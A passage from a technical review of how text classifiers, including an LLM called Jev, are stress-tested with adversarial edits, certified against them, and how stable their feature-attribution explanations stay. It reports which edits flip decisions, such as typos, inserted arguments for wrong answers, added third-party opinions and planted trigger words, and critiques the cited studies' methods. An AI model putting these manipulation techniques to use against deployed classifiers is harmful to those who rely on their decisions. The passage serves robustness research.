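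The check matters more for some tasks than for others. For sentiment on film-review sentences (SST-2), with Jev choosing between options, the rate fell from 93.9% to 73.5%. The original set had only 50 sentences, so the second figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but it is still high. For NevIR, a dataset about negation in which the model picks the relevant passage, the rate fell from 98.0% to 20.4%. This larger drop is plausible because changing one word can reverse which passage is relevant.

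The check can wrongly reject or accept an edit. An edit that changes Jev's answer may also change GPT-5 mini's, even though a person would still give the original answer, and the check then discards a real failure. A language model may also recover the answer to a familiar general-knowledge question after an edit has made the question nonsensical, and the check then accepts the edit. Even when both versions of a text make sense, they can get the same answer but differ in meaning. For the final benchmark, Lan and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 compare the meanings and a human reviewer decide on every text edit, but the rates above were measured before that review.

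The comparison between tasks has another weakness. Lan and colleagues used all eight of their text-editing methods on only four datasets, and left out the two most expensive on the rest to save computation. The four datasets have Jev's highest checked rates, from 52.0% to 70.4%, while no other group exceeds 39.7%. Some of the apparent robustness on the other tasks may come from weaker searches. These are the results for four of the methods on SST-2, with both answer formats combined:

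| Method | What it edits | Average queries per search, four datasets | Raw success | Checked success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 115 | 22.4% | 18.4% |
| TextFooler | Words | 329 | 30.6% | 12.2% |
| SememePSO | Words | 2,027 | 64.3% | 13.3% |
| Charmer | Characters | 5,756 | 94.9% | 59.2% |

Before the check, methods that use more queries succeed more often. After it, DeepWordBug beats two methods that use several times as many queries, because most of the word replacements that fooled Jev also changed the correct answer or at least confused the checkers. Four ordinary paraphrases of each sentence fooled Jev on only 2.0% of samples, or 1.0% after the check. A model can therefore have excellent average robustness but very poor worst-case robustness to edits that don't change the correct answer.

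Hu and colleagues also found that validity depends on the kind of edit. Their review kept 5,586 of 7,802 edited questions. One method added options that were meant to be wrong but close to the correct one, and many of them were also correct. Without the review, that method's success rate would have been 38.4% instead of 8.3%. The review was stricter with edits that had fooled at least one model, so invalid edits that fooled none were more likely to stay in the total and lower the measured rate. Reviewing successful and failed edits equally strictly would avoid this but take more work.

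### Counting several edits of one text

When a benchmark has several fixed edits of each text, there are two ways to calculate the success rate. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if edit $j$ of text $i$ makes the classifier wrong, and let $K_i$ be the number of edits of that text. Lan and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{sample}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} \max_j s_{ij}}{|C|}, \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{candidate}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C}\sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in C} K_i}.$$

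Suppose ten texts have eight edits each, and one edit succeeds on each of five texts. The sample-level rate is 50% (5 of 10 texts), which is closer to worst-case robustness. The candidate-level rate is 6.25% (5 of 80 edits), an average over already optimised edits.

Hu and colleagues' main result is that their edits flip 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, counting each pair of a question and a method separately. At least one of the twelve methods flips Jev's decision on 91.5% of the questions that Jev answers correctly.

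Neither rate reflects how often the model is right before the text is edited. On the 141 text edits in the final *DecisionRobust* benchmark, the small model GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M had the lowest attack success rate of 30 models, 11.4%. But it gave the correct answer for only 49.6% of the texts before editing and 46.8% after. The accuracy of OpenAI's decision model fell more, from 91.4% to 77.9%, but remained far higher. Reports of attack success rates should therefore include accuracy both before and after editing.

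### Models that change their answer without an edit

Some models, including Jev, can answer identical requests differently. If a text is close to the boundary between two labels, its label may change without any edit, and a search will count this as a success. If an unchanged text gets the wrong label in 5% of calls, a search that makes 100 harmless edits has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

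To establish a clean-rerun baseline, the tester sends the unedited text repeatedly and records how often the answer is wrong. Lan and colleagues sent each request to Jev eight times and counted a sample as failing if any of the eight answers was wrong. No SST-2 sample failed, but 10.0% of a group of 30 questions about security incidents did. The attack success rate for that group was 26.7% before the label check and 10.0% after it. The checked rate equals the rerun rate, so there is no evidence after the check that the edits had any effect. In every other group, the checked rate was higher than the rerun rate.

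A search selects the edits that happened to do well, including those that succeeded by luck. Hu and colleagues reduce this problem by testing each edit again with new calls after the search has ended. They send the original and the edited question three times each, and count the edit as a success only if the model answers the original correctly at least twice and the edited version incorrectly at least twice. Of 2,388 calls with unedited questions, 4 gave a wrong answer, a noise floor of 0.17%.

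### One model, many robustness figures

The 46.3% from *JevAdvBench* combines very different edits. These are the rates for some of them on Jev:

| Edit | Correct decisions flipped |
|---|---|
| New order of the answer options | 2.4% |
| Paraphrase of one passage | 8.0% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% |
| Character edits | 24.1% |
| Added opinion of a third party about the answer | 57.5% |
| Added argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% |

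(The overall figure also includes prompt injection, in which the added text contains commands to the model. That is a separate threat, and resistance to rewording is little guide to it.)

Jev appears fairly robust when tested only with synonyms and paraphrases. However, inserting a bad argument is over eight times as effective as using a synonym at changing Jev's answer, although neither should change the correct answer. Even high-confidence decisions can change. In one example, Jev chose the right option for a customer's question with a confidence of 1.00, but after a flawed argument was inserted, it chose the wrong one with a confidence of at least 0.96.

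The two benchmarks gave different results for the same version of Jev, even when only character edits are compared. These edits flipped 24.1% of decisions in Hu and colleagues' tests, while Charmer's had a checked success rate of 59.2% on SST-2 and 28.4% on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues allowed at most 1,024 queries and protected digits and certain key words, whereas Charmer used 5,756 queries on average. The texts and validity checks also differed, so these results don't show how much of the gap each difference explains.

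For 586 of the 862 questions in *JevAdvBench*, the reference answer is Jev's own stable answer from ten runs, though three language-model agents later checked such labels and agreed with 98.8% of them. This makes Jev's clean accuracy of 92.9% hard to interpret. It affects the flip rates less, because a decision should not change under an irrelevant edit, whichever answer is right.

### Replacing the search with a proof

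If a search finds no edit that changes the classifier's decision, such an edit may still exist. Testing every combination of word substitutions would settle the question in principle, but there can be too many to test. If each word of a 20-word text has 8 permitted synonyms, there are 9 choices per position and $9^{20} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$ variants. At a million queries a second, testing them all would take about 385,000 years.

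A bound makes this unnecessary. Take a linear classifier that adds up a contribution $c(w)$ for each word, and let the margin $m(x)$ be the score of the predicted label minus the score of its closest rival. If $S(w_i)$ is the set of synonyms for word $i$, the most that replacing this word can cost is

$$\ell_i = \max\Bigl(0,\ \max_{w' \in S(w_i)} \bigl[c(w_i) - c(w')\bigr]\Bigr),$$

and every variant $x'$ satisfies

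$$m(x') \ge m(x) - \sum_i \ell_i .$$

Suppose the margin is 2.0, and only three words have synonyms that lower it, by at most 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. In the worst case, replacing all three words lowers the margin from 2.0 to 0.5. It is still positive, so no combination of synonyms can change the label. Checking this for the 20-word text takes 160 comparisons, one for each synonym.

In the linear case, the bound is exact. If the margin had been 1.4, making the three worst replacements together would have changed the classifier's decision. In a neural network, the effect of one replacement depends on the others, and a bound has to allow for combinations that may never occur. One standard method, interval bound propagation, gives each input number a range and calculates the range of values each layer can produce. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method often fails to certify safe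 texts.

### Current certificates for word substitution

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use a bound that resembles the linear case. Let $\delta_j$ be the change in the $j$-th input number when synonyms replace words, and let $M_{ij}$ be a number that the rate of change of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ never exceeds. Then

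$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| .$$

They train the network to keep the $M_{ij}$ small as well as to classify correctly. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit $T_{ijk}$ on curvature, which is how quickly the rates of change themselves vary. Their bound is

$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k| .$$

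*S-GBT* describes its result as tighter certified robustness, but for a given network its bound is looser than the earlier one. The first term is already a valid bound, and the second term is never negative. Curvature helps only if the first term uses the actual rate of change at $x$ instead of its maximum anywhere. For example, a network with one input might have a maximum rate of 1, an actual rate of 0.1 at $x$ and a curvature limit of 2. If the input changes by 0.2, the earlier bound is 0.2, the *S-GBT* bound is 0.24, and a bound with the actual rate would be 0.06. Training for low curvature may still produce a more robust network, but that is a separate claim from the bound being tighter.

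Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics. They measured it by using one search method, PSO, to look for text changes that fool the network. PSO may have missed some, so the figure is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, not a proven guarantee. It also covers only texts that the network classified correctly before the search. The network classifies 63.3% of the full test set correctly, so about 57% of all texts would be classified correctly both before and after this search.

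The best rival is the earlier method, with 67.3% accuracy under the same attack and 72.8% on clean text. If the 67.3% also refers only to texts classified correctly, it corresponds to 49% of all texts, and the new method is better by 8 points. If it refers to all texts, the new method is worse by 10 points. The second reading is plausible because no rival's accuracy under attack exceeds its clean accuracy, while the new method's does in ten of twelve comparisons.

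### How much a certificate covers

The certificates in *S-GBT* cover only texts in which each word is either kept or replaced by one of its 8 nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in an embedding space. They don't cover typos, deletions, insertions or synonyms outside that list. Bouri and Saoud note that most certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym list, which is unrealistic because an attacker can use any word. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" can also be close together in an embedding space because they occur in similar contexts, and a certificate would then cover a replacement that should change the label.

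Some certificates set a maximum change in the embeddings instead of listing words, and they can cover fewer edits than they seem to. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compared a toy classifier's certified distance, 0.0001, with the distances between words. The certified distance was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing, so the certificate did not cover a typical typo. The distance would have to be about ten times larger to reach even the closest synonyms. The comparison is rough because the certificate lets every position in the text change at once, while a typo changes only one.

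Certificates based on edit distance cover insertions, deletions and substitutions. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of these edits that turns one text into another. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), a 2025 method called LipsLev builds convolutional classifiers whose output can change only by a limited amount per edit. If the predicted label outscores the others by a large enough margin, it is therefore guaranteed not to change within a given number of edits.

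Another approach, randomized smoothing, works with any classifier. As *CluCERT* (2025) describes it, one makes many randomly altered copies of the text, classifies each and returns the most common label. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the copies by deleting words at random. (They work with tokens, but the argument is the same.) If two texts differ in $r$ substituted words and each word disappears with probability $q$, all the differing words disappear from a copy with probability $q^r$. What remains is then the same for both texts. If a share $p$ of the copies of the original get the predicted label, the share for the edited text is therefore at least

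$$p - 1 + q^{\,r},$$

a bound that also appears in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026). It holds for insertions and deletions too, since these do less damage to the overlap between the copies. With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.95$, the share is at least 0.85 after one edit, 0.54 after five and 0.48 after six. The label has a guaranteed majority for up to five edits of any kind.

The drawback is that each copy loses 90% of its words. A 300-word review still has about 30 left, but a 20-word one has 2, and few classifiers could reach a share of 0.95 from two words. Deleting fewer words does not help, because with $q = 0.5$ the bound can't certify even one substitution. Huang and colleagues therefore let the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. The share $p$ is also estimated from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. It applies to the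 majority vote over damaged copies, not to the original classifier's prediction on the whole text.

Huang and colleagues report that their method increases the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This number grows very quickly with each certified edit. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about $2 \times 10^{30}$ ways to replace exactly five tokens, so going from no certified edits to five would produce an increase that large.

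Another problem with a certificate for arbitrary edits is that it covers edits that should change the label. For example, "The film was superb" and "The film was dreadful" differ by one word substitution. If a certificate proves that no single edit changes the first sentence's positive label, it also proves that the classifier wrongly labels the second sentence positive.

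## Whether the explanation stays the same when the decision does

An edit to a text can change the explanation without changing the label. In their 2026 study of business software, Zhang and colleagues describe classifiers that screened cases for human resources and financial compliance. The classifiers were accurate enough, but auditors objected to the explanations because correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag.

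Explanation stability is how little the weights change when the text changes slightly. It differs from prediction robustness, which concerns only the label, and from faithfulness, which concerns whether the weights are right. An explainer that gives the first word of every text a weight of 1 and all other words 0 produces perfectly stable explanations, but they contain no information about the classifier.

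A faithful explainer can't be perfectly stable, because its weights have to change when the classifier relies on different words, even if its prediction stays the same. In the earlier review with "superb" and "wonderful", the probability of "positive" is 0.9 with either or both words and 0.5 with neither. If a typo turns "superb" into "suprb", which the classifier doesn't recognise, the probability is still 0.9 but now depends entirely on "wonderful". The leave-one-out weight of "wonderful" therefore correctly rises from 0 to 0.4.

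### Measures of stability

Yeh and colleagues proposed max-sensitivity, the largest change in the weights that any small change to the input can cause. They define it over all inputs within a fixed distance of $x$, which suits images. For text, the set of allowed edits $A(x)$ can take the place of that distance:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, x) = \max_{x' \in A(x)} \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert .$$

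Testers usually estimate the maximum from a sample of edits, so they may miss the edit that changes the weights most. The score also depends on the scale of the weights, so dividing every weight by ten makes any method look ten times as stable. As Yeh and colleagues point out, an explainer that always returns the same weights gets the best possible score.

Two simpler measures use only the ranking. The top-word flip rate is the share of edited texts for which the highest-weighted word changes (the earlier flip rate counted label changes). Top-five overlap is the number of words that appear in both top-five lists, divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists with four words in common score 4/6, or 0.67.

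The flip rate is strict when two words have nearly equal weights, because a small change can reverse their order. For leave-one-out, the lead that keeps the top word on top can be calculated. Suppose an edit replaces some words without moving the others, and changes the predicted label's probability by at most $\varepsilon$ for every version of the text with one word deleted. The full text's probability is part of every weight and cancels when two weights are subtracted, so one word's lead over another is the difference between two deletion probabilities. The edit can change that lead by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the top word stays on top if it leads every other word by more than $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a lead of 0.03 is large enough, but a lead of 0.01 may not be.

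In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) proved upper bounds on how much the weights can change for removal-based methods in general. They also found that the weights are more stable when the model is smoother, meaning that its output changes less for a given change in the input. A robust label does not guarantee smoothness, because the probability can fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing the label.

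### Six classifiers compared

Zhang and colleagues measured the stability of leave-one-out weights for six classifiers. Two of them, BERT (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million), are encoders, which read the whole text in both directions. The other four are decoders, large language models that predict the next token, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took 200 texts from each of three datasets (film-review sentences from SST-2, news articles from AG News and full film reviews from IMDB). They applied six kinds of edit at three severities to every text, which gave 64,800 cases across the six models.

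| Model | Top word changed | Top word changed, among cases with the same label | Label stayed the same | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 47.1% | 99.2% | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% | 46.5% | 100.0% | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 14.7% | 12.5% | 96.1% | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 15.0% | 13.3% | 96.3% | 0.850 |
| Qwen 14B | 11.9% | 10.5% | 96.8% | 0.866 |
| Llama 70B | 8.3% | 7.5% | 98.5% | 0.894 |

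On average, the top word changed in 47.0% of cases for the encoders and 12.5% for the decoders. The encoders' labels hardly ever changed, so label changes don't explain their result. The encoders look somewhat better on top-five overlap. Their score of 0.61 means that the two lists usually shared three or four of their five words, so some of the changes in the top word may be words with similar weights switching places.

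The kind of edit mattered even more than the model:

| Edit | Flip rate, encoders | Flip rate, decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Word shuffling | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

The decoders' flip rates for typos were 72–74% lower than the encoders'. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap is a property of the models, and they recommend large decoders where auditors need consistent explanations. By their estimate, an explanation from a 70-billion-parameter model costs 636 times as much as one from BERT.

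### How the study matches words

The study's formula for the flip rate compares the positions of the top words, but Zhang and colleagues give no rule for matching positions after an edit moves the words. This matters a great deal for deletion. If "superb" is the top word of "the film was superb", deleting "the" moves it from fourth position to third, and a comparison by position counts a flip although the top word is the same.

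Comparing the words themselves would cause a different problem, because replacing the top word with a synonym would always count as a flip. The edits change 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, so they should replace the top word in roughly one case in ten. The reported flip rate for synonyms is only 2–3%, which suggests that the software compared positions.

If so, the decoders' low flip rate for deletion needs explaining. When ten words are deleted from a 100-word text, a top word in the middle almost always changes position, so the flip rate should be close to 1 unless the top word is usually near the beginning. The study's rule for ties could put it there. If a very confident model returns the same probability whichever word is missing, every weight is zero and the rule selects the leftmost word. The rule does the same for the edited text, so the explanation counts as stable although it contains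 no information.

Zhang and colleagues recognise that very confident predictions could produce artificial stability. They checked for this by keeping only the cases in which the label stayed the same, but this keeps all the cases in which every weight is zero. Better checks would be to report how often words tie for first place, or to calculate the weights in log-odds, which still vary when the probability is close to 1.

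After back-translation, the top word changed in at most 3% of cases. This is hard to explain under either matching rule, because translating a long review into German and back normally changes many words and their positions. Perhaps the translation step often returned the original text.

### Architecture, size or training

Even if the matching is sound, the comparison can't show why the decoders are more stable. The smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. Size may well matter, because the flip rate fell from 14.9% for the two smallest decoders to 8.3% for the largest. The models also differ in that the decoders follow a prompt, while encoders normally need training on labelled examples.

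RoBERTa's results raise a more basic doubt about whether it was trained for the task. Its label practically never changed in 10,800 cases, including some in which the edits altered a fifth of the characters. A classifier that gives every text the same label would produce this result, which could happen if the layer that converts RoBERTa's output into labels was never trained. The leave-one-out weights would then be tiny fluctuations, and almost any edit could change the top word. Accuracy figures for the encoders would settle the matter, but the paper gives none. A fairer experiment would train a small decoder and a small encoder on the same examples, check that both are accurate, and match each word to its counterpart in the edited text.

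The study has an advantage over most tests of stability because leave-one-out weights are exact for single deletions. If the classifier is deterministic, any change in them is a real change in how it responds to deletions. LIME's weights can also change through sampling noise, even if the text stays the same. In a smaller comparison with BERT on film-review sentences, the top word changed in 74.4% of cases for LIME and 58.9% for leave-one-out. Repeated LIME runs on the unedited texts would be needed to tell how much of this difference is noise.

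### A paraphrase test that compares different texts

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different measure, the Explanation Stability Score. They calculated SHAP weights for many texts, then averaged the cosine similarity of the weights across pairs of texts with the same label. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of weights are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. They then replaced about 20% of the words with synonyms and calculated the score again.

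For BERT on SST-2 test sentences, the score fell from 0.110 to 0.095. Across the study's two datasets, it fell by 10–14% for BERT and 9–10% for RoBERTa. Sakib and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had more robust explanations, but in their table its score fell by 13–23%.

The score compares the explanations of the original texts with each other, and then those of the paraphrased texts with each other. It never compares a text's explanation with that of its own paraphrase, so it does not measure whether paraphrasing changes the explanation. Two positive reviews can rightly have very different weights, since one may praise the acting and the other the music. If the software compares weights by position, even "a superb film" and "this film is superb" would score 0 when all the weight is on "superb". The fall in the score shows that explanations of different texts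 became slightly less alike after the replacements. Comparing each sentence's weights with those of its own paraphrase would be easy here, because replacing single words leaves most positions unchanged.

### Comparing only texts with similar outputs

When the weights change after an edit, the cause may be either the explainer or the classifier. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that most stability tests don't separate the two. In one of their examples, a little random noise made the model misclassify about half of the copies of an image, and slightly more noise raised this to 85%. Changing along with those predictions would not make an explanation worse.

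Their alternative, output similarity-based robustness, averages the change in the weights over inputs that the model itself treats as similar:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x)\rVert_2\bigr], \qquad |F_y(x') - F_y(x)| \le \delta, \quad \lVert x' - x\rVert_2 \le \rho .$$

Here $F_y$ is the raw score of the predicted label before the softmax, $\delta$ limits how much this score may change, and $\rho$ limits how much the input may change. Lower is better. Kiourti and colleagues find suitable inputs by training a small image generator for each original image.

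They compared explanation methods on accurate and inaccurate versions of the same image classifiers. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order for both versions, while an older measure of sensitivity did not. On one dataset, for example, the older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the accurate model and fourth for the inaccurate one. The consistent order is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the new measure assesses the explainer separately from the classifier, because a measure that favoured methods with small weights could be just as consistent.

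The experiments also used a loose definition of similar outputs. For the example images, the raw score could change by up to 5. If there are two labels and the other label's score is fixed, a fall of 5 can lower a label's probability from 0.993 to 0.5. Kiourti and colleagues chose a high limit to include as many similar images as possible, but this requires little more than that the label stay the same.

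A tester could apply the idea to text with a tighter limit, such as accepting only edits that change the probability by at most 0.02. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) does something similar for network traffic, accepting only changes that keep the predicted class the same and the confidence similar. The tester should also report the share of rejected edits, because a classifier may look very stable when only a few mild edits are accepted.

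A classifier can give similar outputs for different reasons. In the review with the typo, the probability is exactly 0.9 before and after, but the weight of "wonderful" has to change. Another measure, relative output stability, would give this case an even worse score. It divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in the model's raw outputs, so the ratio becomes very large when the outputs barely change (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*). For methods other than leave-one-out, the tester also needs to check the weights against actual deletions in both texts. If the weights are accurate for both, the classifier's reasons have changed.

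An explanation method can be made both more stable and more faithful. Yeh and colleagues combined several methods with SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of the input. For Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits, this lowered max-sensitivity from 0.77 to 0.22 and infidelity from 2.75 to 1.52. But in Kiourti and colleagues' tests, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method and had the lowest fidelity. The two studies removed information from the images in different ways, which can change how methods rank on any test of faithfulness.

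### Explanations after the label changes

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, study the opposite case, where a small edit changes the label. They argue that the model's reasons must then have changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. They searched for such edits to texts from three datasets and compared the word rankings before and after, using a rank correlation $\tau$ that handles lists of unequal length. Their score is $(1 - \tau)/2$, which is 0 for the same order, 0.5 for unrelated orders and 1 for a complete reversal.

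For BERT on SST-2, with word replacements, LIME scored 0.74, SHAP 0.71, Integrated Gradients 0.53 and the plain gradient 0.17. Manna and Sett treat a low score as a sign that an explanation is unfaithful, and present passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

High scores are less impressive than they look, because the two explanations are for different labels. With only two labels, the probabilities sum to 1, so each leave-one-out weight for "negative" is the weight for "positive" with its sign reversed. Switching the label being explained therefore reverses the whole ranking and gives a score of 1, even if the text and the classifier's behaviour are unchanged. This would also help explain why every method except the plain gradient scored lower on AG News, which has four labels. Explaining the same label before and after the edit would remove the problem.

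### What a proof can guarantee

Someone who controls the input can also deliberately change an explanation without changing the prediction, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes for image models. Some researchers have therefore looked for explanations with proven guarantees.

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, prove one for a form of randomized smoothing. Each damaged copy of the text keeps a random $k$ of the $d$ words and masks the rest, and a base classifier $h$ casts one vote per copy. The weight of word $i$ for the winning label $\hat y$ is

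$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\bigl(h(z) = \hat y \mid i \in z\bigr),$$

where $z$ is the set of words that a copy keeps. The probability is the share of votes for $\hat y$ among copies that contain the word. The vote already requires these predictions, so the explanation costs almost nothing extra.

The guarantee concerns an attacker who changes up to $T$ words and thereby flips the label. It gives a minimum number of the changed words that must appear among the $e$ highest-weighted words of the new explanation. A small example shows why this is possible:

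1. A text has 20 words and each copy keeps 4. Whichever word one looks at, 60% of the copies that contain it vote "positive" and 40% vote "negative".
2. The attacker changes one word and flips the label. To do this, at least another 10% of all copies must switch to "negative".
3. Only copies with the changed word can switch, and these are 20% of the total. At least half of them must therefore switch, which raises their share of "negative" votes from 40% to at least 90%.
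4. Any other word shares only 3/19 of its copies with the changed word, so its share of "negative" votes can rise to at most 56%.

The changed word must therefore have the highest weight for "negative". The guarantee is weaker when more words are changed or the vote is closer. It is easier to satisfy when the explanation includes more words, and trivial when the explanation includes every word in the text.

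In practice, Wang and Jia estimate the shares from 10,000 copies, so the guarantee holds with 99% confidence. They also tested the method on IMDB reviews with planted trigger words that fooled the vote. The five highest-weighted words included 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison favours their method because they calculated its weights for the vote but, to save computation, calculated the Shapley values for the base classifier.

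The guarantee does not cover explanation stability as defined here, because it applies only when the label changes. The weights may still change freely when the label stays the same. The guarantee also covers only the voting classifier, so a company that uses BERT directly can't rely on it. The weights also don't predict the effect of removing a word. In a text of 20 words, if 90% of copies vote for the winning label, a word the classifier ignores still gets a weight of about 0.9/20, or 0.045. Wang and Jia prove that the order of the weights matches that of the Shapley values for the vote, but the sizes mean something different.

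Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" in yet another sense. They keep only the words that an explanation highlights, add back up to $r$ of the other words at random, and measure how often the label stays the same. About 150 samples are enough to estimate this rate to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, for any classifier. The rate is closer to a measure of sufficiency, because it shows whether the highlighted words are enough to keep the label when some context returns. For a RoBERTa classifier of tweets, it differed little between explanation methods. The paper also offers a certificate of "hard" stability, which is supposed to mean that no such addition changes the label, but sampling can only show that label-changing additions are probably rare.

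For images, there are proofs that the weights themselves stay stable. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies the attribution of individual pixels by adding random noise to the image. A similar guarantee for text would have to cover typos, synonyms and deletions, and specify which words in the edited text correspond to which in the original.

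## Testing weights and robustness on the same classifier

Feature weights describe how a classifier's output should change when words are deleted, so a tester can use them to predict which deletions will change its label. The tester can then run the classifier on the altered texts and compare its labels with the predicted ones to check both whether the weights are correct and whether the original label is robust.

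### The predicted flipping set

Suppose a linear classifier gives a four-word review log-odds of 1.0 for "positive", made up of contributions of +0.8, +0.5, +0.3 and −0.6. The label is positive as long as the log-odds are above zero. Removing the top word leaves 0.2, so the label should stay the same. Removing the top two leaves −0.3, so the label should flip. These two words are the predicted flipping set. (The probability of "positive" goes from 0.73 to 0.55 and then to 0.43.)

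Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, propose explaining a decision by a set of inputs that changes the decision when all of them are changed, but not when only some are. The review has two such sets, because removing the words with weights of +0.8 and +0.3 leaves −0.1 and also flips the label. The words with weights of +0.5 and +0.3 are therefore interchangeable for this decision, although their weights differ.

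Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that weights alone can't explain a decision. If a lender's system rejects an applicant and the largest weights belong to income and loan amount, the applicant can't tell from the weights whether changing one or both would reverse the decision. With a linear classifier, the applicant could work this out from the total log-odds, but with any other classifier, someone has to change the inputs and run the classifier again.

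They also point out that an input with a large weight may not affect the decision. Suppose a classifier gives a support ticket a 0.99 probability of belonging to the billing team if it contains "refund" and "invoice", 0.6 if it contains only "refund", and 0.1 if it lacks "refund". Leave-one-out gives "invoice" a weight of 0.39, but deleting "invoice" never changes the label. If the company only routed tickets automatically above 0.8, deleting "invoice" would stop the ticket from being routed automatically, so the tester has to know the threshold before looking for changed decisions.

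### Flips that come early or late

When a classifier isn't linear, the label may flip earlier or later than the weights predict. For example, three words might together add 1.5 to the log-odds while a fourth subtracts 0.6, for a total of 0.9. Each of the three words has a Shapley value of 0.5 whether they act separately, any one of them is enough for the full 1.5, or all three are necessary.

| Words removed | Log-odds implied by the weights | Any one word is enough | All three words are necessary |
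|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

According to the weights, the label should flip after two words are deleted. It flips after three deletions if the words are redundant and after one if they depend on each other. The Shapley values are correct in both cases, but they are poor predictors of how many deletions change the label.

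Other causes can produce the same pattern. An early flip may come from damage to the text, which the tester can check by deleting the same number of random words. A late flip may mean that the weights are too large or in the wrong order. The tester can check this by looking for a smaller set of words whose deletion flips the label, such as by trying all 45 pairs among ten candidate words, including some with low weights. If a pair with low weights flips the label and the top pair does not, the order is wrong for this purpose. If no pair flips it, redundancy is more likely.

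Standard measures of faithfulness count label flips without considering when the weights predict a flip. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes two: the share of texts whose label changes when the top word is removed (higher is better), and the average share of words that must be removed before the label changes (lower is better). The exact weights of the linear classifier above score zero on the first measure, because removing its top word alone can't flip the label. Both scores depend on the strength of the decision as well as the accuracy of the weights. Edin and colleagues suspect that these measures also favour models that rely on few words.

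The same confusion affects a well-known criticism of attention weights. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) removed items in order of attention and found that many models changed their decision only after losing a large fraction of them. It concluded that the highest-weighted items were often not the reason for the decision. But decisions changed late under every removal order it tried, which would also happen if the items were redundant.

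Counting flips weakens the circularity objection. As Huang and Chan note, a method that measures the effect of removal has less of a built-in advantage when the test counts flips than when it measures changes in probability.

### Four combinations of results

The weights can be right or wrong, and the decision can be robust or fragile:

- **Right weights, robust decision.** A review contains six words of praise that each add 0.5 to the log-odds. Deletions have the effects that the weights predict, and no typo or synonym changes the label.
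- **Right weights, fragile decision.** The blog post *LIME* (2016) explains why a classifier gave a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The weights implied that deleting "Host" and "NNTP" would lower this to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the post reports that the result was close to this. The label flipped as predicted, although the message was still about the same subject.
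- **Wrong weights, robust decision.** In the earlier review with "superb" and "wonderful", leave-one-out gives both words a weight of zero. A typo in either word leaves the label alone, but the weights are badly wrong about deleting both.
- **Wrong weights, fragile decision.** A classifier checks only for "Host", and an explanation gives all the weight to "God" and "evidence". Deleting those two words does nothing, while deleting "Host" flips the label.

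The last combination is the most dangerous because the explanation gives a sensible reason for a decision that actually depends on a header. In the second, the weights are useful because they reveal the fault.

A robust decision makes wrong weights harder to detect if the tester looks only at labels. *Faithful to Whom?* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives the example of "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier rates as about 99% positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the three words with the largest weights, lowers this to 72%, and masking "The" as well raises it to 86%. The label never flips, so a measure based on flips gives the explanation the worst possible score, even though it found the words that mattered most. Recording the probability or log-odds at each step avoids this problem.

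### The newsgroup classifier on other texts

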